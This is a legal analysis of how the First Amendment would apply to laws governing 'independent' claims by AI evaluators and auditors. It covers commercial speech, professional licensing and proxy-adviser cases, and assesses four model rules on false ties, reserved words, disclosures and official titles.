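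Judges disagree about how far the lenient test extends. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied the intermediate test, since the Supreme Court has used the lenient test only for laws aimed at misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might win later, and the company appealed.

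### How courts recognise commercial speech

A price in a shop window is plainly commercial speech, but many advertisements do more than propose a sale. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court had to classify pamphlets that a condom manufacturer wanted to mail to the public, one of which was mostly about sexually transmitted diseases. The Court considered whether the pamphlets were advertisements, whether they referred to a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single factor was enough, and a statement did not have to meet all three, but the combination made these pamphlets commercial speech. The manufacturer still won because the federal ban on mailing them failed the intermediate test.

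The justices added that a company cannot avoid regulation of its product claims by also mentioning public issues. A developer that put a sales pitch in an essay on AI safety would still be advertising.

Sometimes the commercial part of a message cannot be separated from the rest. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of their past collections had gone to the charities. The state argued that this requirement concerned only the fundraisers' fees. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the Supreme Court held that even if the required statement was commercial in the abstract, it lost that character when "inextricably intertwined" with a charity's fully protected appeal. The Court applied strict review and struck the requirement down.

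The word "inextricably" limits this rule. A year after *Riley*, in *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, the court considered a company that sold housewares at parties in student dormitories, where it also gave talks on home economics. The court classified the parties as commercial speech because the company could have sold its goods without the talks.

### A developer's advertisement and an auditor's sales pitch

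If a developer advertises a chatbot as "independently tested", the claim meets all three *Bolger* factors for commercial speech because it appears in an advertisement, refers to a product and is meant to sell it. The claim gets intermediate protection if it is truthful and none if it is deceptive. The FTC's cases over seals and rankings also depend on the rule that deceptive commercial speech is unprotected.

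A system card is less obviously an advertisement, since it may run to hundreds of pages on a model's risks. Judge Bernal's reasoning suggests that parts of it are still commercial speech. Whether a developer hired an outside tester, and on what terms, is a fact that a hospital could use to compare chatbots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has refused to treat some mandatory company reports as commercial speech because companies had to give opinions in them on contested subjects, such as which online content harms children. A developer's view of how likely AI is to destroy humanity would be closer to those opinions.

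An auditor whose website offers companies "independent AI audits" is proposing a sale. The offer is commercial speech even though the service consists largely of research and writing. Lawyers' services do too, and the Supreme Court has treated their advertisements as commercial speech since the 1970s. The auditor's nonprofit status matters little, because an offer to test a company's model for a fee would be commercial whoever made it. SecureBio, a nonprofit, asks some companies to cover its costs. *Fox* suggests that the sales page would still count as commercial speech if the same website carried essays on AI policy.

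### An evaluator that asks for donations

METR and many other nonprofits in the field raise money from donors. Courts do not treat an appeal to "support independent evaluation of AI" as commercial speech. The Supreme Court has given charitable appeals full First Amendment protection since 1980, because charities combine them with information and arguments about their cause. Under *Riley*, a state law requiring evaluators to list all their ties before asking for a donation would probably face strict review.

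States can still punish fraud. For-profit telemarketers in Illinois raised about $7 million for VietNow, a veterans' charity, and kept roughly 85% of it. According to the state, they told donors that a significant share would go to specific services for veterans, and one donor reported hearing that it was 90% or more. The telemarketers argued that the First Amendment barred the state's lawsuit, but the Supreme Court unanimously let it proceed in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003).

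The Supreme Court allowed Illinois's fraud suit partly because fraud is hard to prove. The state had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the telemarketers knowingly made a false statement about something important, intended to mislead donors, and did mislead them. Failing to mention their fee would not have been enough by itself.

An evaluator that told donors "we take no money from AI companies" while a developer secretly paid half its budget would be highly vulnerable to a fraud lawsuit. One that called itself independent without mentioning its staff's friendships at AI companies would be much less vulnerable. The FTC can act against a misleading sales claim without proving intent, so the same statement carries more legal risk for a commercial auditor seeking clients than for a charity seeking donations.

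### The same evaluator's research report

Suppose the evaluator now publishes a free report on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and labels it an independent evaluation on the first page. The report isn't an advertisement in the ordinary sense, and the product it refers to belongs to someone else. The evaluator's economic motive is also uncertain. It earns nothing from readers, although a respected report might bring it donations, future access to models or, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a government licence.

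A government lawyer could argue that the words "independent evaluation" are a separate claim that promotes the evaluator, and that, as in *Fox*, the evaluator could have published its findings without them. The evaluator's lawyer could answer that the claim is part of the research, because readers need to know who did the work and under what conditions to judge the findings, just as they need to know how many tests the evaluator ran. The second argument seems stronger the more specific the evaluator is about its funding and access, because those facts bear directly on the results. It is weaker when the word "independent" simply appears beside the evaluator's logo.

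The closest decision is *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (9th Cir. 2021). NutriSearch published a guide rating nutritional supplements and claimed to be independent of the companies it rated. Ariix, a supplement maker, alleged that a competitor was secretly paying the guide's author in return for top ratings. Consumer guides normally have full First Amendment protection, but the majority ruled that this one could count as commercial speech if the allegations were true, because it would effectively be a disguised advertisement for the competitor.

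For AI evaluators, this reasoning is partly circular. If a developer secretly pays for a favourable report, judges may treat the report as advertising and give a false claim of independence no protection. If the evaluator has no such arrangement, its report is ordinary research and has full protection. So a judge may have to investigate whether the evaluator is independent before deciding how strictly to review a rule about calling oneself independent. *Ariix* gives little guidance on evaluators with milder ties, such as free computing power from the developer.

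The First Amendment gives some protection even to lies told outside commerce. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices wrote that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment, and applied a test close to strict scrutiny. Two others preferred an intermediate test because the false statements concerned easily verifiable facts, but agreed that the law went too far.

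The four justices accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable things, such as a job. Congress rewrote the law in 2013 to cover people who falsely claim a medal to gain a tangible benefit. A prosecutor could try the same approach with an evaluator that lied in a research report about its founder's past job, and might argue that it lied to get access to a developer's unreleased models and computing power, which are very valuable. If the evaluator gained nothing and harmed no specific person, punishing the lie would be very difficult.

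The justices in *Alvarez* also reasoned that other people can expose a lie. The four justices suggested that the government put a list of medal recipients online, where anyone could check it. There is no such list of payments and job offers between developers and evaluators. So a government has a better argument for regulating claims of independence than it had for claims about medals, though no court has ruled on that argument.

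### Can a state license AI auditing as a profession?

States license doctors, lawyers and accountants, who do much of their work by speaking or writing. If assessing AI is a profession too, a state might hope that courts would review its rules for assessors only lightly, whether or not the assessors' statements are commercial. Some appeals courts once recognized a category of "professional speech" with reduced protection.

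The Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that the clinics would probably win their challenge. It recognised only two situations in which professionals' speech gets less protection. A state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and it may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. Under the second, a state can require surgeons to explain the risks of an operation, because operating without informed consent would be an assault.

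The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made the conduct exception harder to use. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them support a minor's gender transition. Lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of treatment, but the justices reversed them, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles only spoke, so calling her words a treatment did not turn them into conduct. He added that Colorado was regulating both the subject of her speech and the views she could express.

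Colorado also argued that states had always licensed medicine. Gorsuch replied that the first bill to license counsellors dated from 1976, and that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the opinions its members may hold. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech on a subject without favouring one side would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought the law restricted speech only incidentally, as part of regulating medical care.

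Critics and supporters read the decision broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, an opinion article, argues that it greatly reduces what states and professions can demand of professionals' speech. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, calls it a warning to states whose AI bills require disclosures. Both readings go further than the decision, because the majority kept the exception for factual disclosures and based its ruling on Colorado's preference for one viewpoint.

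From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a covered AI audit to register. The law does not favour a viewpoint, since an auditor may conclude either that a developer complies with the law or that it does not. Its conditions concern conflicts of interest and procedures, which are closer to qualifications than to opinions. Auditors also do things other than speak, such as inspecting and testing a company's systems. These features make the law much easier to defend than Colorado's.

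An auditor could still argue that the law regulates speech, because it applies only to assessments on a particular subject and an audit ends in a written report. Appeals courts disagreed about similar cases after *NIFLA*. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard a case in which Mississippi had sued a company that drew property boundaries on satellite photographs for banks. It ruled that the state had to defend its surveyor licensing law under the First Amendment. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, upheld that state's surveyor licensing law against a drone photographer who wanted to sell maps. It treated the law as a rule about professional conduct and applied an intermediate test. Both rulings came before *Chiles*, and Kagan's question remains open.

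The answer may depend on whom the auditor works for. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after he was convicted of, among other things, taking a client's money. The Supreme Court let him publish because the law on investment advisers exempted genuine publications with a general readership. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have relied on the First Amendment instead. He thought the government could license professionals who take charge of a client's affairs and use their judgment for that client, but not people who offer the same opinions to the general public, because they are publishing.

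Under White's test, a state could require registration from an auditor that a developer hires to check its controls, but not from a blogger who reads the developer's published safety framework and argues that the company is violating it. California's agency would therefore be wise to say that AB 1405 excludes such critics. Only two other justices joined White's opinion, but his distinction has influenced lower courts, and Jackson quoted the opinion in her dissent.

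An evaluator such as METR is harder to classify. It has a developer's permission to work inside the company, but it takes no fee and writes for the public. The more independent an evaluator is, the less it resembles a professional serving a client, and the weaker the argument for licensing it. Financial auditors also owe a duty to the public, and nobody doubts that states may license them, but they have a client that hires and pays them, and states have certified accountants since the 1890s.

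Even a valid licensing scheme would cover only the licensed work. A state that wanted to control the word "independent" in other documents would be regulating the word itself, as Louisiana does by barring licensed counsellors from calling their work "psychological". Two trauma therapists are challenging that ban. Their lawyers argue in the Center for Individual Rights' *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* that the term accurately describes the therapists' work and that the Supreme Court's decision helps their case. If they win, other states would find it harder to restrict an ordinary word that people can use truthfully.

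### Ratings and recommendations in court

Recent lawsuits over published ratings and recommendations give a better idea of how judges might treat an evaluator's report. The largest group concerns proxy advisers, firms that advise pension funds and other large investors on how to vote their shares. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business, and Republican-led states object to their advice on climate and diversity.

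Texas acted first with SB 2337, which applies when a proxy adviser considers "nonfinancial factors", such as environmental or social goals. The adviser must then tell its clients and the company concerned, and state on its website, that the advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest. The Texas Attorney General's *Defendant's Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes this as consumer protection for shareholders who pay for advice. Both firms sued, and on August 29, 2025, three days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it against them.

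In *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*, the judge issued only a brief order after a hearing, according to The Climate Litigation Database, so the Texas case gives little guidance on how the First Amendment applies. The state dropped its appeal in November 2025 and lost a motion to clarify the order in May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Court Blocks Texas AG's Enforcement of New Proxy Advisor Law* reported a trial date of February 2, 2026. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, the courts had not finally decided the merits of any of these cases.

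Holly Teeter, a federal judge in Kansas, gave fuller reasons for blocking a similar law in *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Kobach* (2026). The law required an adviser that recommended voting against a company's management to either provide a detailed financial analysis or announce that it had not made one, but required nothing of an adviser that sided with management. Teeter found that this discriminated by viewpoint, and the state did not argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny.

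Teeter also applied the *Bolger* factors, in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kansas Proxy Advisory Transparency Act Likely Violates First Amendment* (2026). She concluded that the recommendations did not advertise or offer anything for sale: "The recommendations are the product." Being paid to speak does not make the speech commercial, and the clients had already agreed to pay for the service of getting recommendations, whatever those turned out to be.

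The same reasoning would protect an AI evaluator's findings, even if the developer paid for them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But the comparison with proxy advisers is imperfect, because their clients are the investors who use the advice. When a developer pays for an evaluation of its own model and then quotes it to customers, the arrangement is closer to the one alleged in *Ariix*.

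In Indiana, a judge found it unnecessary to decide whether the advice was commercial speech. The Climate Litigation Database's *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Rokita* reports that she assumed it was and still blocked the state's law under intermediate scrutiny. The state had not shown that any client was confused or deceived. Indiana appealed in July 2026, and in October the firms also won an order against Oklahoma's law.

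None of these rulings protects a firm's advertising about itself. Glass Lewis offers its clients "independent research", and the Kansas judge did not consider whether a state could punish that phrase if it were false. States have challenged how ISS describes itself. Florida sued in November 2025, alleging that the firm misled clients by not disclosing that environmental and social goals influenced its recommendations. The Nebraska Attorney General's complaint against ISS quotes the firm's descriptions of its research. These are allegations, but they concern what a seller said about its service, which governments have much more power to regulate.

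The civil-liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that it may act on AI companies' marketing claims but not on the substance of their systems' output. The equivalent for evaluators would be to regulate their marketing but not their reports, although a report that describes its author as independent contains some marketing as well as substance.

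NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC shows how an inquiry into a rating body can threaten speech. NewsGuard rates news websites for reliability, and the agency's leaders thought its ratings were biased against conservative outlets. In May 2025 the FTC demanded nearly all of its records since 2018. According to the complaint that NewsGuard (2026) filed in federal court in February, the agency also approved a merger of two advertising groups on the condition that the new company not use ratings like NewsGuard's. NewsGuard called its ratings protected journalistic judgments. The FTC had already denied, when it rejected an earlier objection, that its demand for records was retaliation.

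The FTC withdrew the demand on April 17, 2026, after NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages, as the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* recounts. The institute, which sided with NewsGuard, called this a major victory. The withdrawal ended the burden on the company but set no precedent, and the merger condition was a separate order.

Regulators can still obtain records from firms whose opinions have full First Amendment protection. *SEC Can Get Proxy Adviser's Client Voting Data, Judge Says* (Perera, 2026) reports that on November 24 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered the proxy adviser ISS to tell the SEC who its clients were and how they had voted. The judge found that the First Amendment did not protect those client relationships and that ISS had not shown political retaliation. A regulator checking an AI evaluator's claim of independence would want similar records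 of payments and contracts. Because Trump administration officials had openly distrusted some evaluators for their ideology, those evaluators might try to prove retaliation, which ISS failed to do.

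## Would a restriction survive a First Amendment challenge?

Whether a restriction would survive depends on what it forbids. A law against lying about a fee is easy to defend. A law restricting use of the word "independent" is harder to defend because it would bar some statements that are arguably true. Legislators could also require companies to disclose their ties, or protect only a title that the government awards.

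| Model rule | What it would do | Who would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A: false ties | Ban false statements about payment, shares, jobs or control over publication in connection with an AI assessment | A developer that advertises "our evaluator took no money from us" after paying it |
| B: reserved word | Allow the word "independent" only for assessors that take no money from the developer, own none of its shares and control their own reports | A paid auditor that calls itself independent, even if it also discloses the fee |
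| C: disclosure | Make anyone who advertises an assessment as independent state who paid, who chose the assessor and what the developer could remove | A developer that advertises "independently tested" and adds nothing |
| D: official title | Let only organisations that the state has approved use the title "designated independent verification organization" | An evaluator that claims the title without the approval |

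### The tests from *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*

The intermediate test for restrictions on commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The Ninth Circuit's *American Academy of Pain Management v. Joseph* (2004) sets out its four steps:

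1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it, and the government wins.
2. The government's interest in restricting the speech must be substantial.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Courts ask only for a reasonable fit here, so the government need not choose the mildest possible rule.

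Much of the argument is about the first step, where courts distinguish two kinds of misleading speech. The government may ban an advertisement outright if it is inherently likely to deceive or if the record shows that it has deceived people. If the advertiser could present the same information without deceiving anyone, the advertisement is only "potentially misleading", and the government must prove that its restriction satisfies each of the other three steps.

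Disclosure requirements can qualify for the more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, holding that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about an advertiser's terms if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

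According to Goldman's *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency* (2023), the Supreme Court has upheld a disclosure requirement under this test only twice, in *Zauderer* itself and in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). The federal law in *Milavetz* required firms that advertised debt relief to state that they were debt relief agencies and that they helped people file for bankruptcy. The Court considered it inherently misleading to promise relief from debt without mentioning bankruptcy, and noted that the firms remained free to add anything they liked.

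### Rule A: false statements about a tie

Suppose an auditor's website says, "We own no shares in the companies we audit", but the auditor does own some. If the auditor challenged rule A, the government would win at the first step of *Central Hudson* without needing a survey or a study, because the statement is false and helps to sell a service.

The government could also punish a false statement about funding without judging the evaluator's findings. Szóka and colleagues describe *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), a case about a publisher whose book recommended a way to reduce the symptoms of type 2 diabetes. The judge declined to assess the book's medical advice as if the publisher were selling a treatment, but found two misrepresentations in its advertising that the FTC could act against. By the same reasoning, a state could act against a false statement about payment in a campaign promoting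 an evaluator's report.

The strongest challenge would come from an evaluator that sells nothing and gets a fact wrong in a research report. The evaluator would cite *Alvarez*, the case about a false Medal of Honor claim, and point out that evaluators make honest mistakes. A nonprofit may not know, for instance, that one of its donors holds shares in a developer. If every such mistake broke the law, careful evaluators might say less about their funding. Legislators could answer both objections by copying the medal law as Congress rewrote it after *Alvarez* and punishing only people who knowingly lie to gain something valuable.

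With that limit, the rule would very probably survive for all kinds of statements. Without it, the rule would almost certainly survive for advertising but would probably fail for research reports. Neither version would cover accurate statements that leave out a tie.

### Rule B: the challenge to a reserved word

Rule B would make it illegal for an auditor to write, "We are an independent firm," even if it added, "The developer paid our fee and had no say in our findings." Many people would call both sentences true.

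The auditor would rely on two Supreme Court cases about professional credentials. In *Peel v. Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission of Illinois* (1990), Gary Peel's letterhead truthfully described him as a civil trial specialist certified by the National Board of Trial Advocacy, a private body. Illinois argued that people would think the state had certified him. There was no majority opinion, but most justices agreed that the state could not ban the statement completely. They thought readers were unlikely to confuse a named national organisation with the state. An AI evaluator that wrote "independent under the AEF-1 standard" could make the same argument, since readers could look up the standard.

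In *Ibanez v. Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled for Silvia Ibanez, a lawyer and accountant whom Florida's accountancy board had disciplined for truthfully listing her private qualification as a certified financial planner. The board could not show that she had misled anyone, and the Court warned that a state cannot meet its burden just by calling a statement potentially misleading.

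The challenge would be strongest in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, because of the Fifth Circuit's *Byrum v. Landreth* (2009). Texas let anyone design interiors but allowed only people with a state licence to call themselves interior designers. The state argued that an unlicensed designer who used the title would mislead customers, who would expect a licence. The court called this argument circular, because it would let a legislature reduce the protection of any word by creating a licence for it. Interior designers do anything from choosing colours to planning commercial buildings, and the court reasoned that the public can hardly be misled about a job with no fixed definition. "Independent" has no fixed definition in AI evaluation either, so the same reasoning could apply.

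The designers won only a preliminary order. Texas then changed its law to let anyone who does the work use the title, according to the Institute for Justice, which represented them. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against Texas in *American Academy of Implant Dentistry v. Parker* (2017), where the state had barred dentists from advertising as specialists in fields that the American Dental Association did not recognise. That decision suggests that a state could not save rule B just by adopting a definition from a private body such as the AI Evaluator Forum.

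Mats Järlström's case in Oregon shows how a rule restricting a professional title can affect a critic. According to the opinion in *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge*, the state's engineering board penalised him after he criticised the formula for timing traffic lights, sent his work to members of the public and told journalists and a public body that he was an engineer. He paid $500 and then sued. *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2019), a statement from his lawyers, reports that in December 2018 federal judge Stacie Beckerman protected his right to share his criticism and to call himself an engineer, and struck down the restriction on the word "engineer" as "substantially overbroad". Like "engineer", the word "independent" has many ordinary meanings.

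### Rule B: the defence

The government could cite *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let Texas ban optometrists from practising under trade names. The Court reasoned that a trade name has no meaning until the public learns to associate it with something, and that its owner can then exploit that association, for example by keeping the name after the optometrists who earned its reputation have left. It also noted that Texas had experience of deception and that optometrists could still advertise facts about their services. Under a restriction on independence claims, AI evaluators could likewise still state who paid them. But unlike a new trade name, "independent" already means something to readers, so *Friedman* would help the government less than it seems to.

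*Accountant's Society of Virginia v. Bowman* (1988) is closer to AI auditing. The Fourth Circuit upheld Virginia's restriction on accountants without a state certificate calling themselves "public accountants". It treated the phrase as a business label, similar to advertising. But Americans had by then dealt with state-certified accountants for decades, so a customer could easily have assumed that a "public accountant" was one of them. No official category of independent AI evaluator exists yet, so customers can't mistake other evaluators for official ones.

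The government's best precedent is *Joseph*, which binds federal trial courts in California. A state law allowed doctors to advertise that they were "board certified" only if the certifying board met certain standards. The American Academy of Pain Management wanted its members to be able to use the phrase. The Academy required two years' experience and a two-hour multiple-choice exam, while the state's standards called for at least 16 hours of exams. More than 80% of the Academy's members had joined without taking its exam.

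The Ninth Circuit upheld the law. The judges reasoned that California had given "board certified" a special meaning by statute, so a doctor who used the phrase without meeting the conditions misled people, and the First Amendment did not protect the claim. The law would also have passed the remaining steps of *Central Hudson*. Doctors could still advertise their membership of the Academy, and the state did not have to require a disclaimer instead. The judges distinguished *Peel* because Illinois had banned all claims of specialist certification, while California had set up a way for doctors to qualify to use the phrase.

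In *Palmer v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California extended this reasoning. Three nurse practitioners with doctorates in nursing wanted to call themselves "Dr." while telling patients that they were nurses. Bernal ruled against them because the state reserves the title for physicians in medical settings. He also found that some patients had mistaken one of the nurses for a physician. He treated the title as commercial speech even during a consultation, because it advertises expertise and helps to keep patients. A government might extend that idea to the word "independent" on the cover of an evaluator's report, though a public report is much less closely tied to a sale than a consultation is.

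The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the nurses, argues in *Federal lawsuit challenges titling restrictions against Nurse Practitioners* that the government "cannot hijack a commonly used word". The nurses have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to *Federal court agrees*, published by the American Medical Association, which supported the state. If they win, a reserved-word rule for AI evaluators would lose much of its legal support in California.

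### How would judges choose between these cases?

*Joseph* and *Byrum* conflict on whether a statute can make a word misleading by defining it. A court could reconcile them by limiting *Joseph* to words with an established professional meaning. Hospitals, insurers and medical bodies recognised "board certified" before California regulated it, but "independent" has no agreed meaning in AI.

Rule B is therefore more likely to fail than to survive. If it covered research reports and essays, it would almost certainly fail in any court. A narrower version that applied only to advertising for paid audits might have roughly an even chance in California, given good evidence, but would probably fail in the Fifth Circuit. A federal version would face challenges wherever an evaluator or developer could properly sue, and challengers would prefer Texas to California.

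Limiting the rule to advertising would also protect it from an overbreadth challenge. Courts can strike down an entire law as overbroad if too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones, and Järlström won partly on this ground. Courts do not apply the overbreadth doctrine to rules that restrict only commercial speech, which is why the Academy's overbreadth claim failed in *Joseph*.

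### What evidence would strengthen rule B?

The Supreme Court has ruled on a speech restriction that a state defended as a way to keep auditors independent. Florida barred certified public accountants from approaching potential clients in person or by telephone without an invitation. Scott Fane, who had built a practice in New Jersey by calling businesses, sued. The accountancy board relied on a former chairman's statement that an accountant who solicits a client "will be beholden to him" and might bend the rules.

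In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Florida had a substantial interest in keeping auditors independent, both in fact and in appearance. But it ruled for Fane, eight to one, because the board had no evidence, not even an anecdote, that its ban on solicitation protected independence, although 21 states had no specific restrictions on accountants' solicitation. In a report, the accountants' own institute said it knew of no data supporting the board's theory. According to the literature the Court consulted, the main danger came from accountants who depended too much on long-standing clients. A company that wanted an unjustified opinion would do better to pressure its existing accountant than to approach a stranger.

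If a government had to defend rule B, a court would almost certainly accept its interest in honest claims of independence. The government would still need evidence that the ties on its list cause harm. The experiment in Gujarat and the research on credit ratings support a rule based on who pays, who chooses the assessor and whether the assessor is negotiating for a job. This evidence comes from outside AI, but in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) the Supreme Court let a state rely on studies and anecdotes from other places, and even on history and common sense. There is much weaker support for including friendships and shared beliefs. If the rule counted those ties too, a challenger could say that the government had repeated Florida's mistake.

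Research on AI evaluators would be better evidence. If an AI version of the Gujarat experiment found that evaluators picked by the developer reported fewer failures, a state could show that the choice of evaluator biases results. It could then argue that a hand-picked evaluator misleads readers about a real bias when it claims to be independent. This would answer much of the circularity objection in *Byrum*, because the harm would no longer depend on the legislature's definition of independence.

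The government would also need a survey showing what readers think "independent" means, because evidence of bias would not establish that. In *Byrum*, Texas asked people whether it was deceptive for licensed and unlicensed professionals to share a title, but never explained what a licence involved. The court gave the answers no weight. A survey about AI should show people an advertisement for an "independent evaluation" and ask whether they think the developer paid for it.

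Courts differ on how much confusion is enough. In *Palmer*, Bernal relied partly on a survey in which 39% of patients thought that a doctor of nursing practice was a physician. The Fifth Circuit took a stricter view in 2019, when Mississippi's engineering board objected to the name of a chain of garages, Tire Engineers. The court held that the name was not inherently misleading and ruled against the board. In *Express Oil Change, L.L.C v. Mississippi Board of Licensure* (2019), a commentary on the case, a law professor criticised the judges for disregarding a survey that found 55% deception because they thought it proved only potential deception. The professor also asked whether courts would be as sceptical if a private company sued over the same kind of confusion.

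Even strong evidence would not settle the question of fit, which is whether rule B restricts more speech than necessary. In *Peel*, the plurality suggested disclaimers or screening of the certifying bodies as alternatives to a ban. A challenger to rule B would argue that a short disclosure about payment could correct the false impression while letting the auditor use the word. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Joseph*, but other courts might accept it.

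### Rule C: compelled disclosure

The disclosure rule would apply when a company chooses to advertise an assessment as independent, so it resembles the requirements in *Zauderer* and *Milavetz*, which made advertisers add a missing fact to a sales claim. The notice could be short: "The developer paid for this test, chose the tester and could remove confidential information." Each part is a fact about the advertiser's own arrangements, and the advertiser could add an explanation.

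The best challenge would be to argue that the required facts are controversial. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a notice about abortion, and courts have since argued about what else counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the Ninth Circuit's record as mixed. The court upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But courts rejected warnings that acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with topics such as hate speech and misinformation.

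Rule C should survive this challenge if it requires developers to disclose only facts, such as who paid for the test. A rule that made them write about whether the payment compromised the test would probably fail, because that is a matter of opinion. The wording on publication needs particular care. Anthropic would dispute a statement that it "controlled publication" of METR's report, because it can require only narrow redactions, but it could not reasonably dispute that it has the right to require them. An American version of Australia's "Not Independent" heading would be riskier, because it would make an evaluator endorse the government's position in a dispute over what "independent" means.

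Some judges might refuse to use the lenient test, as Bernal did in xAI's case, although he was inclined to find the required summaries factual and uncontroversial. Rule C is closer to *Zauderer*, since it corrects a claim that may mislead. It would have a good chance even under *Central Hudson*, because requiring a single sentence in an advertisement restricts very little. xAI's appeal was still pending in June 2026 and could change how the Ninth Circuit treats such laws.

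Goldman raises a different objection, to laws that make internet services explain how they moderate users' posts. He argues that regulators who can check these disclosures can also investigate and punish editorial decisions they dislike, and that publishers will change their decisions to avoid trouble. An evaluator that publishes research could make the same complaint if officials demanded its drafts and emails to check a disclosure about redactions. The objection is weaker for a developer's advertisement, because an invoice or a contract clause would usually show whether the advertisement is true.

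A required disclaimer may also fail if it is too long. In *Ibanez*, Florida suggested a disclaimer so detailed that it could not fit on a business card, and the Court rejected it. In *NIFLA*, the Court found that a second notice, required of clinics without a medical licence, was unduly burdensome. A two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages in some places. A state could avoid this problem by allowing a short statement with a link to the details.

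Rule C would probably survive a challenge if applied to advertising, and this is much more certain than for rule B. Rule C would probably fail if it covered research reports or appeals for donations, because a court would likely apply strict review, as the Supreme Court did to North Carolina's requirement for fundraisers. A system card would be a closer case, because only parts of it may be commercial speech.

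### Rule D: an official title

Rule D would protect only a claim that the state has approved an organisation. A state can ban an evaluator from falsely claiming a designation, as it can ban any other false advertising. The Fifth Circuit accepted this kind of rule even while ruling against Texas. It said the state could have avoided any constitutional challenge by letting only designers who met its standards call themselves "licensed" interior designers.

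Oregon still has a rule like this after losing to Järlström. The National Society of Professional Engineers emphasised in *Federal court ruling preserves professional engineer designation* that only licensed people may call themselves "professional engineers" or use the initials "PE". Anyone may use the word "engineer", and customers can still check whether someone is entitled to the official title.

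A challenger would have a better argument if the state also reserved the phrase "independent verification organization" without the word "designated", which SB 813 does not do. A university laboratory that verifies developers' claims could then say that the phrase simply describes it. California could cite *Joseph*, where the Ninth Circuit accepted that the ban extended to small variations with the same meaning, such as "certified by a board". But readers already expected "board certified" to imply a particular standard, while the public has barely heard of independent verification organizations.

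The state would also need a fair way to award the title. In *Joseph*, the medical board had published criteria, considered the Academy's application and hired a consultant to compare its standards with the official ones. The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with the accountancy board in *Ibanez*, which could reject any certifying body without any criteria to guide it. California's Government Operations Agency has yet to publish its requirements for AI auditors, and a penalty for misusing the title would be easier to defend once it does.

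A rule limited to "designated" or "licensed" would almost certainly survive. A rule protecting the bare phrase would probably survive in California once people recognise it as an official title, but the outcome in Texas would be uncertain. A rule that also reserved "independent evaluator" would face the same problems as rule B. Rule D would also change current practice the least, because an evaluator with large ties to a developer could still call itself independent.

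### Vague definitions

A court could strike down any of these rules for being too vague. The Constitution forbids laws that leave ordinary people guessing at their meaning or let officials enforce them as they please, and courts apply this standard more strictly when a law restricts speech. The Academy argued in *Joseph* that the law was too vague, but lost because the law listed three definite ways for a certifying board to qualify.

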